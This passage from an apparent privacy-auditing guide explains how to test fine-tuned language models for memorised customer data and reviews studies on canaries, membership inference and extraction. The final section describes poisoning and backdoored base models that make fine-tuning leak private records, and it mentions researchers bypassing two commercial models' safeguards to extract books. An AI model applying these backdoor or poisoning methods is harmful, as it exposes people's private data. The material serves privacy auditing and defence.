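These canaries contain no private data, so testers can read and repeat them freely. But the 3,000 canaries, repeated ten times each, replaced 6.4% of the training data, and large numbers of the strangest ones made the model worse at its main task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using fewer in production and planting them in the final training run, so that the test covers the model customers will use. Testers can instead train a separate test model with the same settings, which keeps invented service codes out of the real assistant but doubles the training cost.

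Testers can also use canaries to check a dataset that a tuned model has written. Some companies share synthetic records, believing they contain no real person's data. Mitchell and colleagues had their tuned model write 100,000 emails, then fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model could still complete some of the original canaries, although releasing only the synthetic emails leaked much less than giving an attacker the tuned model. As with the number lists that passed on a preference for owls, reading the synthetic records might not reveal the problem.

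### Does membership inference work on language models?

Membership inference usually starts from the fact that a model finds its training data less surprising than other text. A simple score compares the tuned model with its base:

$$s(z) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(z) - \log p_{\text{base}}(z).$$

Suppose a ticket has a log-probability of −240 under the base model and −180 under the tuned model, so its score is 60. An unseen ticket from the same week might score 50, because fine-tuning has taught the model how the company writes. To judge whether 60 is unusually high, the tester needs scores for tickets that the company held back from training.

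Researchers measure how well such scores work with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Membership inference attacks have performed poorly on pretraining data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for almost every kind of text except computer code. One reason is that the training data was so large that the models saw most of it only about once. Another is that "unseen" text usually overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred there.

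Duan and colleagues attribute earlier, more impressive results to a flaw in the tests. The training records were older than the unseen ones, so a method could succeed by recognising the date. *Leak It* (Maricato, August 2026) shows how serious this flaw is. On one widely used benchmark, a classifier that only counted words, without querying a language model, reached an AUC of 0.97.

Weak methods might still explain the weak results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using one of the strongest known methods, which compares the target with many reference models trained on different random subsets of the data. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each attack. The method clearly beat guessing, but the AUC stayed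 below 0.7 under typical pretraining conditions.

More passes through the data made membership easier to infer. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.744 on a model trained twice on half of a dataset, compared with 0.620 on one trained once on the whole dataset. On another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Since fine-tuning usually involves several passes through a small dataset, membership inference should work better on the router company's assistant than on its base model.

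The training method also greatly affects detection rates. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a detection rate of 82.6% for GPT-2 after full fine-tuning on news articles, but only 1.5% after LoRA fine-tuning on the same data. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and an adapter does not always give this much protection. Mitchell and colleagues achieved perfect membership inference on an adapter for Gemma 3 12B, using unusual canaries that each appeared ten times. With an adapter, tests may miss ordinary records that appear once or twice but still detect unusual or repeated ones.

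The dispute is therefore mostly about pretraining. Membership inference is useful for auditing a fine-tuned model when testers have canaries or held-back tickets to set the threshold, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular document was in a vendor's pretraining data. Researchers are also building fairer comparisons of the methods. For example, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tests 15 methods on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and separately tests how shifts in the data affect the methods.

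Correctly identifying a record as training data doesn't mean that anyone can extract it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that their method rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. But the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership alone can still be sensitive. It reveals little about somebody whose ticket is in the router company's dataset, but if somebody's record helped to train a debt charity's assistant, it reveals that they asked for help with debt.

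Small edits to a training text can also make the method give a false negative. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in training texts, the methods they tested confidently classified the altered copies as unseen, although the copies held nearly the same information. A tester should therefore use the tickets exactly as the company trained on them, not cleaned-up copies.

### How averages hide the worst records

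Suppose 20 of the router company's 20,000 tickets leak on half of all attempts and the rest never leak. The average leak rate is 0.05%, the same as if every ticket leaked once in 2,000 attempts, so the average doesn't show that 20 customers' data is badly exposed.

Maricato found this pattern in Pythia models. He gave the 2.8-billion-parameter version the start of a document and measured how much of the rest it reproduced across repeated samples. This measure was no better than the word-counting classifier at telling training documents from unseen ones. Yet the model reproduced at least half of the hidden text for 18% of the training documents, compared with 4% of the unseen ones. Combining all the documents also concealed that nearly all of this difference came from computer code, with almost none in ordinary prose.

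Maricato then tested whether the model would reproduce real contact details from 500 training documents, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. For each detail, he gave the model the text immediately before it and took 32 samples. As a control, he repeated the query with text from an unrelated context. He counted a document as leaking only if the model produced the exact detail after the original text but not after the unrelated text. The 6.9-billion-parameter model leaked details from 83 documents, or 16.6%.

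The control excludes strings that the model produces everywhere, such as a common support address, but it doesn't exclude good guesses. If the preceding text names an employee and a company, a model may work out the email address from the usual pattern without having memorised it, so the figure of 16.6% may be somewhat too high. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for phone numbers, which made up 19 of the 83 leaks. Running the same test on unseen documents would show how often the model guesses correctly.

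Maricato concludes that audits should report extraction for each document instead of relying on an average membership score. This is clearly right for a company that holds customer data, because it needs to know which customers' details leak and how easily.

### Running the test

A full test of the assistant combines these measures:

1. List what must not appear, such as customers' contact details, serial numbers, passwords and internal notes. Decide for each what counts as a match, and list public details, such as the company's helpline, that the assistant is free to give.
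2. Choose the target tickets and a matched set that the company never trains on. A random split is best, because tickets from different months can differ for reasons unrelated to memorisation.
3. If training hasn't started, plant canaries that appear different numbers of times, and hold back a second set from the same source.
4. Turn each record into probes. Use the text before the sensitive detail as a prefix, at more than one length, and also write the sort of question that a customer might ask.
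5. Send the probes through the production route, with the same system prompt, filters and document store that customers get, at several sampling settings. Then repeat them with the document store disconnected and the system prompt cleared.
6. Search the outputs for exact and near matches.
7. Send the same probes to the base model.
8. Record the number of attempts and matches for every record, following whatever rules the assessment sets for handling recovered data.

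Suppose the company chooses 300 target tickets and 300 matched ones. Taking 32 samples of each ticket at each of two settings requires 38,400 queries, or 76,800 if the company also tests the base model. With 32 samples, a tester has a 97% chance of catching a ticket that leaks on one attempt in ten, but only a 28% chance of catching one that leaks on one attempt in a hundred. A tester could therefore start with 32 samples for every ticket and take thousands for the most sensitive ones.

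Testers will probably learn more by spending their remaining queries on different prefixes than on many temperatures. In Maricato's experiments, changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 made little difference to how much text Pythia 2.8B reproduced. Prefix length mattered more. With 16 tokens of context, about 8 samples gave most of the benefit of 32, and with 64 tokens a single sample was enough. These results come from one 2023 model, so testers should still try a few settings.

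### Telling a leak from a false alarm

When the assistant outputs a name and address, it may have memorised them from the tickets, but there are other explanations:

| Other explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model invented a plausible person | Search the tickets for the name and address together |
| The detail is public, or the base model already knew it | Send the same probe to the base model |
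| The document store or system prompt supplied it | Repeat the probe with both removed |
| The model copied it from the tester's own prompt | Remove it from the prompt, or replace it with another value |
| The model worked it out from the context | Run the same kind of probe on matched tickets that it never saw |

Searching the tickets for short details can produce false matches. If the company uses six-digit order numbers and 20,000 of them are in the dataset, any invented number has a 2% chance of matching a real one. A thousand invented numbers would produce about 20 matches even if the model had memorised nothing. The tester should count a match only if the number follows the right customer's name or message, which would happen by chance about once in a million attempts.

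If the base model outputs the same address as the tuned model, the tuned model may not have learned it from the tickets, but the output still harms the customer's privacy. If the address came from the base model's pretraining data, retraining on cleaner tickets won't fix the problem.

### What a test without hits can prove

If the true hit rate is $h$, the chance that $n$ independent probes all miss is $(1 - h)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

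$$(1 - h)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx 1\%.$$

If 300 probes produce no hits, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the hit rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of probes, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes with no hits.

This limit's scope depends on the probes. If the tester chose 300 tickets at random and tried each once, the limit applies to the average ticket, so in a set of 20,000, up to about 200 tickets could still leak every time. If the tester tried one ticket 300 times, the limit applies only to that ticket and that prompt. 300 greedy runs of the same prompt count as one probe because they all give the same output.

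The limit also doesn't apply to other kinds of probe. Testing only with polite customer questions doesn't show what an attacker who knows half of an address could extract. A refusal is weak evidence too, since the model may decline one request and still hold the text in its weights. In the production route, a filter may also have blocked a leak before the tester saw it. Customers are then protected only while the filter works, and the company should know this.

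### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the tester can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: queries and outputs | Search for known strings and count how often they appear over repeated attempts | Telling real customers' details from invented ones; ranking canaries |
| Grey-box: also token probabilities, or documents about the data | With probabilities, calculate extraction probability in one pass, exposure and membership scores | Switching off the adapter; confirming a match without the tickets |
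| White-box: also the weights and training data | Do all of this, check every match against the tickets, switch off the adapter and train reference models | Covering every possible prompt |

A company that tunes a closed model through a vendor falls between these rows, but it can still plant canaries and check every match against its own dataset. It can calculate exposure only if the vendor provides token probabilities, and Maricato notes that closed services increasingly restrict access to them. Without them, the company can still use Mitchell and colleagues' reconstruction score, which needs only the model's outputs and a set of canaries the company held back.

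An outside tester who arrives after training can't plant anything in the training data. They can still test real tickets if the company shares them, but they also need tickets that weren't in the training data for comparison. The router company's 500 test tickets would work if the training set contains no near-copies of them.

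## What have tests found fine-tuned models to have memorised?

Tests have found that fine-tuned models can leak both records from their fine-tuning data and text that the base model memorised in pretraining. Small models reproduced about half or more of the contact details that appeared 50 times in their training answers, while details that appeared only in the inputs were much harder to recover. The largest leaks were of pretraining text. Commercial models fine-tuned on one novelist's work reproduced most of the text of some books by other writers.

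### Names the model never had to write

A customer's message to the router company may contain a surname and address that the agent's reply never repeats. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether such input-only data can leak. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GretelAI-Financial | About 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages | Identify the type of document |
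| Pathology reports | 2,553 German reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours | Fill in five fields |
| Discharge summaries | 26,306 German hospital letters from 1996 to 2014 | Write the follow-up plan |

The team masked any personal data in the follow-up plans, so the model never had to write a real name. They trained adapters for seven open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, but ran most experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, with 10 to 25 passes through the data. To test for leaks, they gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether its next 25 tokens contained that name. A stronger version of the test also supplied the name's first letter.

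The fine-tuned model output personal data, but the base model, which had not been trained on these records, also output much of it. On the financial documents, the probe recovered 10.0% of personal details before fine-tuning and 11.3% afterwards. Synthetic documents often contain stock names such as John Doe, which a model can guess.

On the discharge summaries, the overall rate fell from 0.93% for the base model to 0.60% for the tuned model, mainly because the tuned model stopped guessing postcodes. The number of correct postcodes dropped from 775 to 30. A tester who probed only the tuned model would have counted 1,378 leaked details without knowing that the base model produced 2,148.

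Names are a better test because they are harder to guess. Given the first letter, the base Llama 3.2 1B produced 25 correct names. The tuned model produced 91 in one run, but only 29 to 36 in four more runs with different random seeds. Across these five runs, the number of distinct names was 12 to 15, compared with 15 for the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model repeat a similarly small number of names more often.

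Szep and colleagues also counted every output that matched any name in the dataset, whether or not it belonged in that document. With the first letter supplied, the base model had 9,638 matches and the five tuned models averaged 9,835. Without it, the base model produced 719 distinct names and the tuned models averaged 1,081, though individual runs ranged from 343 to 2,014. Other prompting methods recovered more than ten times as many distinct names, but worked almost equally well on the base model.

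The tuned model also assigned much higher probabilities to the names in the discharge summaries than the base model did. Some of this increase may come from learning how hospital letters are written. Measuring the increase for names in letters held back from training would show how much.

These results show that a tuned model can output names that appeared only in its training inputs, but they are modest evidence that fine-tuning put the names there, and they don't show how it could have. If the loss covers the whole text, the model is trained to predict a name in the input like any other word, but if the loss covers only the reply, as in the formula for supervised fine-tuning, nothing directly rewards that prediction. Szep and colleagues describe what the targets contained but not whether the loss also covered the inputs, so a company that leaves inputs out of the loss can't assume that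 these rates apply to it.

### Frequency, language and task

A name's frequency in the discharge summaries was a poor guide to how often the model produced it. For a name that appeared $x$ times, the best-fitting line for the number of extractions was

$$y = 0.047x + 1.124,$$

so a name with 100 appearances came out about six times. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation. Names in the letterheads were among the most frequent of all, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. They suspect that context and usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. But this analysis used one run of a small model and counted matches with any name in the dataset, so it includes many lucky guesses.

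Language had a small effect. On the financial documents, extraction rates were about 3 to 4 percentage points higher for English and Spanish than for German, Italian and Swedish, and the pattern held across three runs. The comparison didn't subtract the base model's rates, so the gap may partly reflect how well Llama already predicted names in each language before fine-tuning.

Szep and colleagues found the highest extraction rate in the classification task, followed by the follow-up plans and then the pathology reports, whereas earlier research had found that models memorise more when they learn to generate text than when they learn to classify it. But each task had its own dataset, so the differences may come from the documents, the task or both. Within the pathology data, training the model to answer in a fixed format barely changed the number of names it leaked.

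### When the answer contains the secret

The risk is greater when the model is trained to produce the private detail. Schwarzschild and colleagues left the inputs out of the training loss in all their canary experiments, and the models still memorised codes in the training answers, so masking the input doesn't protect anything in the answer.

A model trained on images also memorised hidden codes more readily than visible ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that reads screenshots, to type a reference code. When the screenshot showed the code, median exposure was 1.4 bits after 128 appearances. When they blanked it out, exposure reached the maximum of 14.3 bits after four appearances.

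Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed the model the code with its characters reversed and shifted along the alphabet. After four appearances, the code had an exposure of 8.8 bits, between the results for visible and hidden codes. The model partly memorised the code even though it could have worked it out each time. Support agents often rewrite customers' text, for example by turning a spoken-style date into digits. A model that can already make this change may be less likely to memorise the date, although the researchers offer this only as a possibility.

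These experiments don't answer the question Szep and colleagues raised, because every canary's code was in the training answer. A direct test would put the secret only in the input and train two models, one with the input included in the loss and one without.

### How many copies it takes

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many times a secret must appear in fine-tuning data before a model reproduces it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary examples, with each appearing between 1 and 50 times. The input was the text before the contact detail, and the answer was the detail itself. They trained adapters for four small models for three passes over the data, then gave each model the same inputs and checked whether greedy decoding produced the right detail.

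| Model | Share of details recited | Copies needed for at least half |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.4% at 5 copies, 64.4% at 10, 94.7% at 20 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.9% at 5 copies, 88.1% at 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.7% at 20 copies, 61.7% at 50 | 50 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 6.3% at 20 copies, 45.8% at 50 | Not reached |

The team had used different details at each level of repetition, so they also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at every level. The model recited none of them when each appeared once, 36% at five copies, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty, so repetition caused the increase.

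Noor and colleagues and Szep and colleagues seem to disagree about frequency, perhaps because they repeated different things. Noor and colleagues copied a whole example, so the same words always preceded the same phone number. A doctor's name in 100 hospital letters may follow different words each time, so the model has no single prompt to associate with it. The contact details were also the answers the model had to give, while the names in the hospital letters were irrelevant to the task.

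For the router company, the most exposed customers are probably those whose details appear in near-identical replies, such as repeated delivery confirmations. Customers who appear once are much safer, but still at some risk. When Noor and colleagues sampled ten outputs per detail, Gemma-3-1B reproduced about 0.2% of the details that had appeared only once or twice. That rate would mean about 40 leaks across 20,000 customers, but it is uncertain because it is based on only a hit or so in several hundred attempts.

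The audit was close to a worst case, because one of the ordinary tasks was to find and repeat personal data in a passage. Fine-tuning a support assistant involves less of this. On the other hand, the audit covered only models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the amount of repetition needed varied at least fivefold even among the three smallest. VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy, was the slowest to leak but still memorised new data.

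Noor and colleagues also tested whether common privacy scores could identify the details each model would recite. Pooled across the models, a loss-based score and exposure each had an AUC of 0.69, while a recent membership-inference method had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. In a broader audit with different training settings, the same method had distinguished training data from unseen data with an AUC above 0.96 for several models. A company that used this method to decide which customers' records to remove would therefore miss many of those most likely to leak.

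### What the 2024 benchmark got right

Tests of fine-tuned models used to rely mainly on membership inference. In 2024, Zhu, Chen and colleagues published *PrivAuditor*, a benchmark that applied seven such methods to models including T5, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and GPT-J. They compared several ways of adapting a model to private data and found that the number of weights trained made a large difference to the results.

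On a dataset about companies' climate policies, one of the best methods had an AUC of 0.882 against LLaMA-7B after full fine-tuning, 0.735 after LoRA and 0.629 after prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers to put in front of each input. Full fine-tuning left the training data more exposed but made the model barely more accurate, at 67.7% compared with 67.4% for LoRA and 66.4% for prompt tuning.

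Membership inference became easier with larger models and more passes through the data, and harder with more data. It worked less well on a dataset of database queries, probably because the queries were so similar. The misclassified queries had the same structure as real training examples and differed only in details such as a table name.

*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that memorisation increased with each pass over the training data when training changed the model's weights, but stayed low with methods like prompt tuning. Models trained with these methods also failed to learn new patterns from one of the harder datasets, so they may memorise less partly because they learn less.

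The link between trained weights and leakage is less certain within a single method. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on medical reports about drug side effects. Raising the rank of the LoRA adapter made membership inference more accurate, but the effect levelled off at higher ranks. The value and output matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, contributed more to memorisation than the query and key matrices, which determine which parts of the text that information comes from.

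Szep and colleagues increased the adapter's rank from 8 to 64 and got the same total number of names from the model, although the number of distinct names rose from 17 to 23. These findings are compatible, because a larger adapter could memorise more records weakly without outputting more of them on each attempt. Neither study tested enough models to support recommending a safe rank.

The main change since 2024 is that researchers now try to extract the data instead of treating a high membership score as a proxy for a leak. The benchmark remains useful for comparing training methods, but its numbers come from models that few companies would fine-tune today, and a company can't use them to estimate how many customers' details its assistant would reproduce.

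### Books that the fine-tuning data did not contain

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that was never in the fine-tuning dataset. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, an ordinary task for a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other books and measured how much of the original wording the models reproduced, using 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

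| Fine-tuning data | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o only) | All 81 books | 7.4% of words on average; longest passage 26 words |
| An author's other books | A held-out book by the same author | Up to about 60% of a book |
| Haruki Murakami's books | Books by 32 other authors | Over 80% of some books; passages of more than 460 words |
| Virginia Woolf's novels | *The Handmaid's Tale* | Similar to training on Murakami |
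| Machine-written stories | *The Handmaid's Tale* | Almost no long passages |

For the most heavily memorised books, the models reproduced 85% to 90% of the words. The researchers took 100 outputs for each passage and counted every run of at least five matching words, excluding phrases already in the summary. If 50 outputs each contained a different 2% of a passage, the passage would count as fully reproduced, so these figures don't show that someone could ask for a book and receive nearly all of it. Five matching words can also be a common phrase, which probably explains much of the 7.4% measured before fine-tuning. The long passages are stronger evidence of memorisation, because a model would not reproduce 460 words of a novel by chance.

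### Why the text must have come from the base model

The simplest evidence is that the test books were not in the fine-tuning data and the prompts contained only summaries of them. Fine-tuning on Murakami could have taught a model to write like a novelist, but not the exact words of *The Handmaid's Tale*. To check that the result did not depend on Murakami, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors and got very similar results.

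The three models also reproduced the same books, and largely the same parts of them. For each pair of models, the share of each book that one model reproduced correlated with the share that the other reproduced at 0.90 or higher. The exact words that two models reproduced overlapped 90% to 97% as much as those in two batches of outputs from a single model. Three companies had trained these models separately, so the most plausible explanation is that the companies used many of the same texts in pretraining. Books with more ratings on the website Goodreads were more heavily memorised. This fits the findings on repetition, because passages from popular books appear on many web pages.

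The comparison between Woolf and the machine-written stories is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on Woolf's novels reactivates memorised text because the models saw those novels, but not the machine-written stories, in pretraining. However, the stories were also written in simple language, so they differed from Woolf's novels in style as well. Fine-tuning on literary novels published after the models' pretraining would separate the two explanations. The comparison also used only one test book. These limitations cast doubt on which kinds of fine-tuning data release memorised text, but not on where the leaked text came from.

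It is also less certain that the models learned the text from complete copies of the books. Liu and colleagues searched two large web datasets for the longest passages they had recovered from each book. About 90% of the passages with more than 150 words had no exact match, but ignoring capitalisation and punctuation reduced this to about 13%. Most of these passages were therefore on the web in nearly the same form, although 80 of the 81 books were also in at least one of two well-known collections of pirated books.

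A user may receive memorised text without asking for it. Of the matching passages longer than 20 words, 39.9% in GPT-4o, 21.1% in Gemini and 14.3% in DeepSeek came from a different part of the book than the one summarised in the prompt. These passages tended to be similar in meaning to the requested one, and 23 different summaries produced the same excerpt from *Midnight's Children*. Google's filter blocked some of Gemini's outputs, so the model had memorised more than its results show.

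The effect isn't limited to novels. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public interface caused it to output pieces of *New York Times* articles. Liu and colleagues also cite Borkar and colleagues, who saw a similar effect when fine-tuning on data containing personal details. The router company's tickets contain such details, so a model fine-tuned on them may be more likely to release other people's personal data than the tickets' subject would suggest. Nobody has yet measured this for a support assistant.

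This complicates the usual check on a suspected leak, which is to see whether the base model outputs the same address. Even if only the tuned assistant outputs it, the base model may have memorised it without ever producing it, so a tester also has to search the tickets. An address that isn't in the tickets may still belong to a real person.

### Production models can leak without fine-tuning

Some commercial models recited books before anyone had fine-tuned them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

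| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The measure was much stricter than the one for the fine-tuned models because it counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words in the right order. The longest stretch in these runs was about 9,000 words. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to get the text, but did not have to do this for the other two models.

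Such extensive leaks were the exception. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and for one of the 13 books the researchers' attempts failed with every model. They had mainly chosen books that an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily, so they would probably have recovered less of a typical book. As a control, they tested a novel published after all four models' training data had been collected, and none of the models could continue it.

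Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. The results may not apply to the four models' newer successors. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies and leaked book text with and without fine-tuning, so memorised books found in a tuned model may not come from the tuning.

### What makes a record more likely to leak

The clearest evidence is that repeating a secret makes a model more likely to memorise it, at least when the same words surround the secret each time. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B's memorisation of hidden codes rose steeply with repetition. Median exposure was about 4 bits after eight appearances, and by 16 appearances the model often recited the code outright.

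More passes have a similar effect, but none of these studies compared ten copies in one pass with one copy in ten passes, and the effects may differ. Copies in the same pass can fall close together. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, canaries that appeared twice had higher exposure when the appearances were further apart, though the falling learning rate may explain part of the difference.

Distinctiveness is harder to measure, because a record can be unusual in several ways. A model has to memorise a phone number to get it right, but it may reproduce a standard apology without having memorised any particular ticket. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses two measurements meant to capture this difference, the base model's loss on a record and how far that loss falls after one training step on the record. A low initial loss identifies text the model already predicts well,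 and the fall in loss shows how quickly it learns the rest. Predictions were less reliable for WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, than for other kinds of text. The router company's tickets resemble those conversations, so such a forecast may be unreliable for deciding which tickets are safe.

Savine found that the text LLaMA-2 had memorised best was also the text it predicted best after fine-tuning. This is little help in identifying at-risk records before fine-tuning, because memorising a text makes a model better at predicting it.

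The effect of model size is the least settled. Zhu and colleagues found that membership inference worked better on larger versions of OPT, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Szep and colleagues counted the names that each model produced from the discharge summaries when given the first letter:

| Model | Names before fine-tuning (distinct) | Names after fine-tuning (distinct) |
|---|---|---|
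| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

Within each family, the larger base models produced more correct names, probably because they are better at guessing and at using the preceding text. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct names in the four smallest models and lowered it in the three largest. Larger models may be better at learning that their task doesn't involve writing names, but the table has too little data to show this. The result for Llama 3.2 1B comes from the unusually high run, and the other models' results may vary as much between runs.

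The two studies also measured different things. A larger model could hold clearer traces of its training records, as membership inference suggests, and still reproduce fewer of them because it has learned the task better. In that case, the details would still be in the weights, and a better prompt could extract them.

The models that companies rent are the biggest gap in the evidence. The findings on books come from large commercial models, but they concern pretraining data. The largest model in these studies of private fine-tuning data was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with about 32 billion parameters, and the audit with the most detailed results on repetition tested models only up to about 2 billion. Even among models of similar size, the number of copies needed for a leak ranged from 10 to more than 50, so a company can find its own model's threshold only by planting canaries in the fine-tuning data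 and repeating them different numbers of times.

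## Can someone tamper with training so that the model leaks more?

Someone who controls part of the training can make a model leak more than it would after the ordinary training described so far, including records the attacker has never seen in full. They might supply a tampered base model that a company then fine-tunes on private data, or add poisoned examples to a dataset that several parties share. The measured effects range from barely noticeable to almost complete recovery, depending mostly on how much the attacker already knows and how the victim trains the model.

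### How poison can expose someone else's record

The idea goes back to Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), who showed in *Truth Serum* that attackers can use poisoning to compromise a model's privacy as well as its behaviour. They planted six-digit secret codes, or canaries, in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. An attacker who ranked all million possible codes needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the right one. After the attacker added 64 poisoned passages, about 0.3% of the dataset, the median fell to 230, which corresponds to a rise in exposure from 6.8 to 12.1 bits.

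Making the model memorise more is not enough. If the attacker simply added many copies of a guessed code, the model would rate that code highly whether or not it was the real one. The attacker needs the real record to make as large a difference as possible. For a record $z$, a dataset $D$ and poison $P$, that difference is

$$I(z) = \log p_{D \cup P \cup \{z\}}(z) - \log p_{D \cup P}(z),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability given by a model trained on $S$. Good poison makes the model very unsure of itself around the secret, so that the one true record stands out.

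The drop to 230 guesses is for an attacker who could also choose the text just before the secret. Without that ability, average exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits instead of 11.4. The attacker also had to know roughly eight tokens of the preceding text to gain anything.

Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning did the most harm to the records that were otherwise safest. So a company that removes its most unusual tickets before training can't assume that the rest are safe from poisoning.

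### A tampered base model

An attacker can publish an altered copy of an open-weight model and wait for someone to fine-tune it. Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *Forget to Flourish* using two older models, Llama-2 7B and GPT-Neo 1.3B. They altered each model so that later fine-tuning would overfit more to chosen records, then fine-tuned the altered and unaltered versions on the same data. They used two datasets, one of 20,000 news summaries and one of Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 records of personal data, such as addresses and passwords.

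For extraction, they gave each model the first fifth of 500 training records and counted how many it completed correctly. For membership inference, they used 500 training records and 500 unseen ones. Each cell gives the result for the untampered model, then the tampered one:

| Model and training method | News summaries extracted | Personal records extracted | Membership AUC, personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
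| Llama-2 7B, all weights | 93 → 177 | 8 → 32 | 0.85 → 0.96 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, all weights | 79 → 120 | 42 → 103 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 6 → 18 | 0 → 5 | 0.69 → 0.77 |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA on a 4-bit compressed base | 5 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 0.69 → 0.76 |

Tampering consistently increased leakage. When all of Llama-2's weights were trained, and with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen records, tampering raised the share of personal records correctly identified as training data from 19.2% to 61.6%. The tampered results are the best of several variants, which slightly exaggerates the attack's effect.

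The table also shows that other factors can affect leakage more than tampering does. An untampered GPT-Neo leaked more personal records than a tampered Llama-2, and switching from full training to LoRA reduced extraction far more than tampering increased it. The leak rate alone therefore can't show whether someone tampered with training.

Rashid and colleagues assume the attacker has the opening of every target record before releasing the model. To steal a router customer's address, an attacker would need the first part of the ticket before the company downloaded the model. The loss of model quality was not negligible in every run, although the researchers describe it that way. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and fully trained Llama-2's rose from 9.15 to about 11 on the Wikipedia and personal data. A company would notice the rise only if it had also fine-tuned the genuine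 model.

An attacker can do better if they already have a complete record and only want to know whether the company trained on it. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo in *Privacy Backdoors* and raised the share of personal records identified as training data from 4.9% to 87.4%, again with 1% false alarms. Each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which favoured the attacker.

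Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a different paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, reconstructed individual fine-tuning records with guaranteed success. They also found that loose settings of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, are unsafe when the base model is untrusted. Rashid and colleagues point out that the reconstruction attack requires the fine-tuned weights, which a company running a public assistant would normally keep private.

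The most worrying attack requires neither the fine-tuned model's weights nor any of the records used to fine-tune it. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models a backdoor that made them reproduce users' queries from whatever data they were later fine-tuned on. From 5,000 private examples, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. With a full list of the queries' opening words, the attacker recovered 94.9% from Qwen2.5-32B.

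These figures may not carry over to other set-ups. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, ran the same attack for comparison and recovered between 1.0% and 5.7% of the queries in a finance dataset that Zhang and colleagues had also used. For both Qwen models, this was less than ordinary fine-tuning leaked. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 samples for each opening word, while Furukawa and Oprea averaged 100. The attack also relies on a training loss that covers the queries as well as the replies. Zhang and colleagues note that this is the default in several open-source training frameworks, so a company may be using it without having chosen it.

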